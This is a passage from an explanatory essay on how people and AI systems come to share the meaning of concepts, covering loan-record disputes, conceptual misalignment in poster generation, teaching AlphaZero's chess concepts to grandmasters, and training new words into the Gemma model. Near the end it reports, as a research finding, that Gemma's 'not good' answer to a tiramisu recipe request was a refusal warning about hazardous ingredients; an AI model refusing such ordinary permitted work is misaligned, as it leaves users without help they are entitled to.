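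This is right, and it is why the definition of shared meaning includes "closely enough for the task". But overall agreement on meaning can be a poor guide to agreement in the cases that people correct, because people correct what looks wrong to them, and a difference in meaning can make a record look wrong. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 950 have never paid late, so the bank's count of missed payments means the same to them as to the system. The other 50 have late payments recorded as missed. The bank has also made genuine mistakes in the files of 10 of the 950. If everyone whose file looks wrong to them complains, the bank gets 60 complaints, and in 50 of them the applicant and the system use "missed" differently. Applicants and the system therefore share a meaning in 95 per cent of all files but in only 17 per cent of the disputed ones.

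People can correct a machine without discussing its concepts. An officer can label the refused application "approve" and let the bank retrain the system. People also improve language models by choosing the better of two answers, without saying why. Some kinds of correction therefore don't need shared concepts, and the argument that correction needs shared meaning has to be limited to correction through explanations.

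Labels have their own limits, though. The digit model with the swapped Latin names already gives the right answers, so labelling those answers would not reveal the swap. Marconato and colleagues make the general point that models with understandable concepts and models without them can be equally accurate. Labelling also reduces the vocabulary that people and machines have to share, perhaps to a single word, but that word must still mean the same to both. If an officer uses "approve" for applicants who should get a loan after a phone call, and the system treats the label as a sign of low risk, the system will learn the wrong thing.

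People can also learn how a machine uses a word through trial and error. An officer who handles files every day will soon notice that late payments appear as "missed". She can then leave the record unchanged and ask her manager for an exception. Trial and error is a good way to reach shared meaning, but it doesn't replace it, because her corrections become reliable only once she has learned how the system uses the word.

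Learning by trial can also take many attempts. Marconato and colleagues estimate how many labelled examples an explanation method needs to translate a machine's concepts into a person's, when all the concepts are yes-or-no. If each machine concept corresponds to one human concept, the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of concepts. If the machine mixes the concepts together, the method could need as many as 2 to the power of the number of concepts. For 20 concepts, that is about 20 examples in the first case and could be more than a million in the second. The estimate is for a computer program, but a person working out the same mixture by trial would face as many combinations.

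Examples may also fail to settle what a word means. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life, and Quine argued that all of these would fit whatever the linguist observed. The officer has a milder version of this problem. After seeing three late payments counted as missed, she still can't tell whether the system would count one due on a Sunday that arrived on the Monday. She can look up the bank's written rule, but a neural network that has learned its own concepts has no such rule. The applicant has even less evidence than the officer, having seen only one file.

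### Repairing meaning in conversation

When people mean different things by a word, they usually discover and resolve the difference by talking. Subramonyam and colleagues want people and AI systems to do the same. In their main example, someone asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person imagines bold shapes and little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. Both readings are reasonable. Subramonyam and colleagues call such a difference conceptual misalignment if it matters for the task.

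They describe each side's interpretation as a frame, which lists what matters, what values it should have, how the parts depend on one another, what the limits are and what comes first. It also includes a broader idea of what kind of thing the poster is. Two people can differ in any of these, and each difference calls for a different repair. The table applies this to the poster.

| Part of the frame | Requester | AI | Possible repair |
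|---|---|---|---|
| What matters | Amount of text, simplicity | Colour, lettering, pictures | Add the amount of text to the list |
| Values | Bold shapes | Cartoons | Show two versions and ask which is closer |
| Priorities | Readability | Novelty | Put readability ahead of novelty |
| Kind of thing | Children's museum display | Birthday invitation | Ask for something like a museum poster |

With most current systems, the requester sees only the finished poster and has to guess what went wrong. "Make it less childish" might fix the pictures but spoil the colours. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that the system show its interpretation so the requester can change it directly. The requester could also add information, such as that children will see the poster from across a school hallway, or ask the system to simulate how a child would see it from there. The requester and the system then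 check the result and continue until the remaining differences no longer matter. This may take more work for a small disagreement about a safety requirement than for a large one about decoration.

Nobody has yet tested this framework in a controlled experiment. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it through more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems that users had reported with three earlier systems. One of these systems wrote quiz questions from textbook passages but had trouble identifying what to focus on. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that it may have measured importance by how often a name appeared, while teachers cared about causes and central ideas. But they acknowledge that a difference in meaning may not have caused these problems, and that other repairs might work better.

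The interpretation on the screen may also not be the one that produces the poster. Subramonyam and colleagues accept that it need not reflect what happens inside the model. But it must control what the model does next. Otherwise, a requester who edits it will be acting on a false explanation, like the borrower who halved the sum requested because of a false letter. An experiment could randomly assign people either to edit the displayed interpretation or to write ordinary prompts, then compare how many rounds each group needed and how often a repair spoiled something that had been right.

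In the loan case, conversation alone is not enough. If the officer asks what counts as a missed payment, the applicant's complaint becomes clear within a minute. The poster system can use a new interpretation immediately, but the bank's formula can't, because the weight it gives missed payments depends on how the bank counted thousands of earlier payments. Someone has to go back to the old records and separate the late payments from the unpaid ones.

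### Concepts without a human word

In the cases so far, the person has had a suitable concept, and the problem has been to match it with the machine's. A machine may also use concepts that no person has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human, and then tried to teach the concepts to four top grandmasters.

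The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the numbers inside AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it was easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. They took the second result as a sign that the concept was new.

The grandmasters received no names or definitions for the concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. In one early puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then pulled it back. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, and called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player found AlphaZero's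 plan in none of the four puzzles on that concept before seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and in two of four afterwards.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 after. If all the puzzles had been equally hard, a gain this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100. But Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so easier puzzles or practice alone could explain part of the gain. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which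 counted as a failure.

The grandmasters seem to have learned part of a machine's concept from a handful of examples, without having a word for it. But they were exceptionally well prepared. Schut and colleagues chose them partly because people learn new ideas most easily when those ideas are just beyond what they can already do. A club player might learn nothing from the same examples. Nobody tried to correct AlphaZero, so the experiment doesn't show that experts could use such concepts to find a machine's mistakes.

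Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for machine concepts. A familiar word encourages people to assume that the machine's concept matches their own. For example, researchers named part of a neural network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new name would have reminded people that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out yet. A short word is also easy to reuse and combine with others.

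Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but think it would be too clumsy for regular use. How much this matters depends on the concept. The bank doesn't need to coin a word, because "not there on the due date" is short and clear. A new word would be more useful for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, if players wanted to discuss it often.

Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to teach a language model a new word. They added the word to the model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word. The training data were prompts containing the word, each with a better and a worse answer. Because nothing else in the model changed, it behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent.

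Researchers tested new words on Gemma, an open model from Google. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. On the test questions, Gemma never produced the requested length with "ensure", but often did with the new word. Another new word was used to request variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7 when trying to guess a randomly chosen number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including the right number. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after 10 guesses. With the new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

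People use these two words to tell the machine what they want, and the words can work even if people and the machine don't fully share their meaning. A word trained on long and short answers will also pick up any other difference between them. If the long answers also contained more headings, the word might come to mean "long, with headings", which would be a form of concept leakage. Users would notice only if they wanted one without the other.

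Hewitt and colleagues trained a third word to carry meaning in the opposite direction, from the machine to people. Gemma scored its own answers out of 5, and the word came to stand for whatever separated its highest-scoring answers from its lowest. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 when the researchers asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were "extremely not" good. The "not good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe was a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. A reader can infer that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but one example doesn't show what else it scores low.

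No people took part in these tests, so they don't show whether using the new word would teach someone which answers Gemma scores as good. Researchers could test this by showing people answers written with and without the word and asking them to predict which of two new answers Gemma would score higher. A comparison group would see the same answers with the ordinary word "good". If Hewitt and colleagues are right about familiar words, that group should make more mistakes where Gemma's standard differs from their own.
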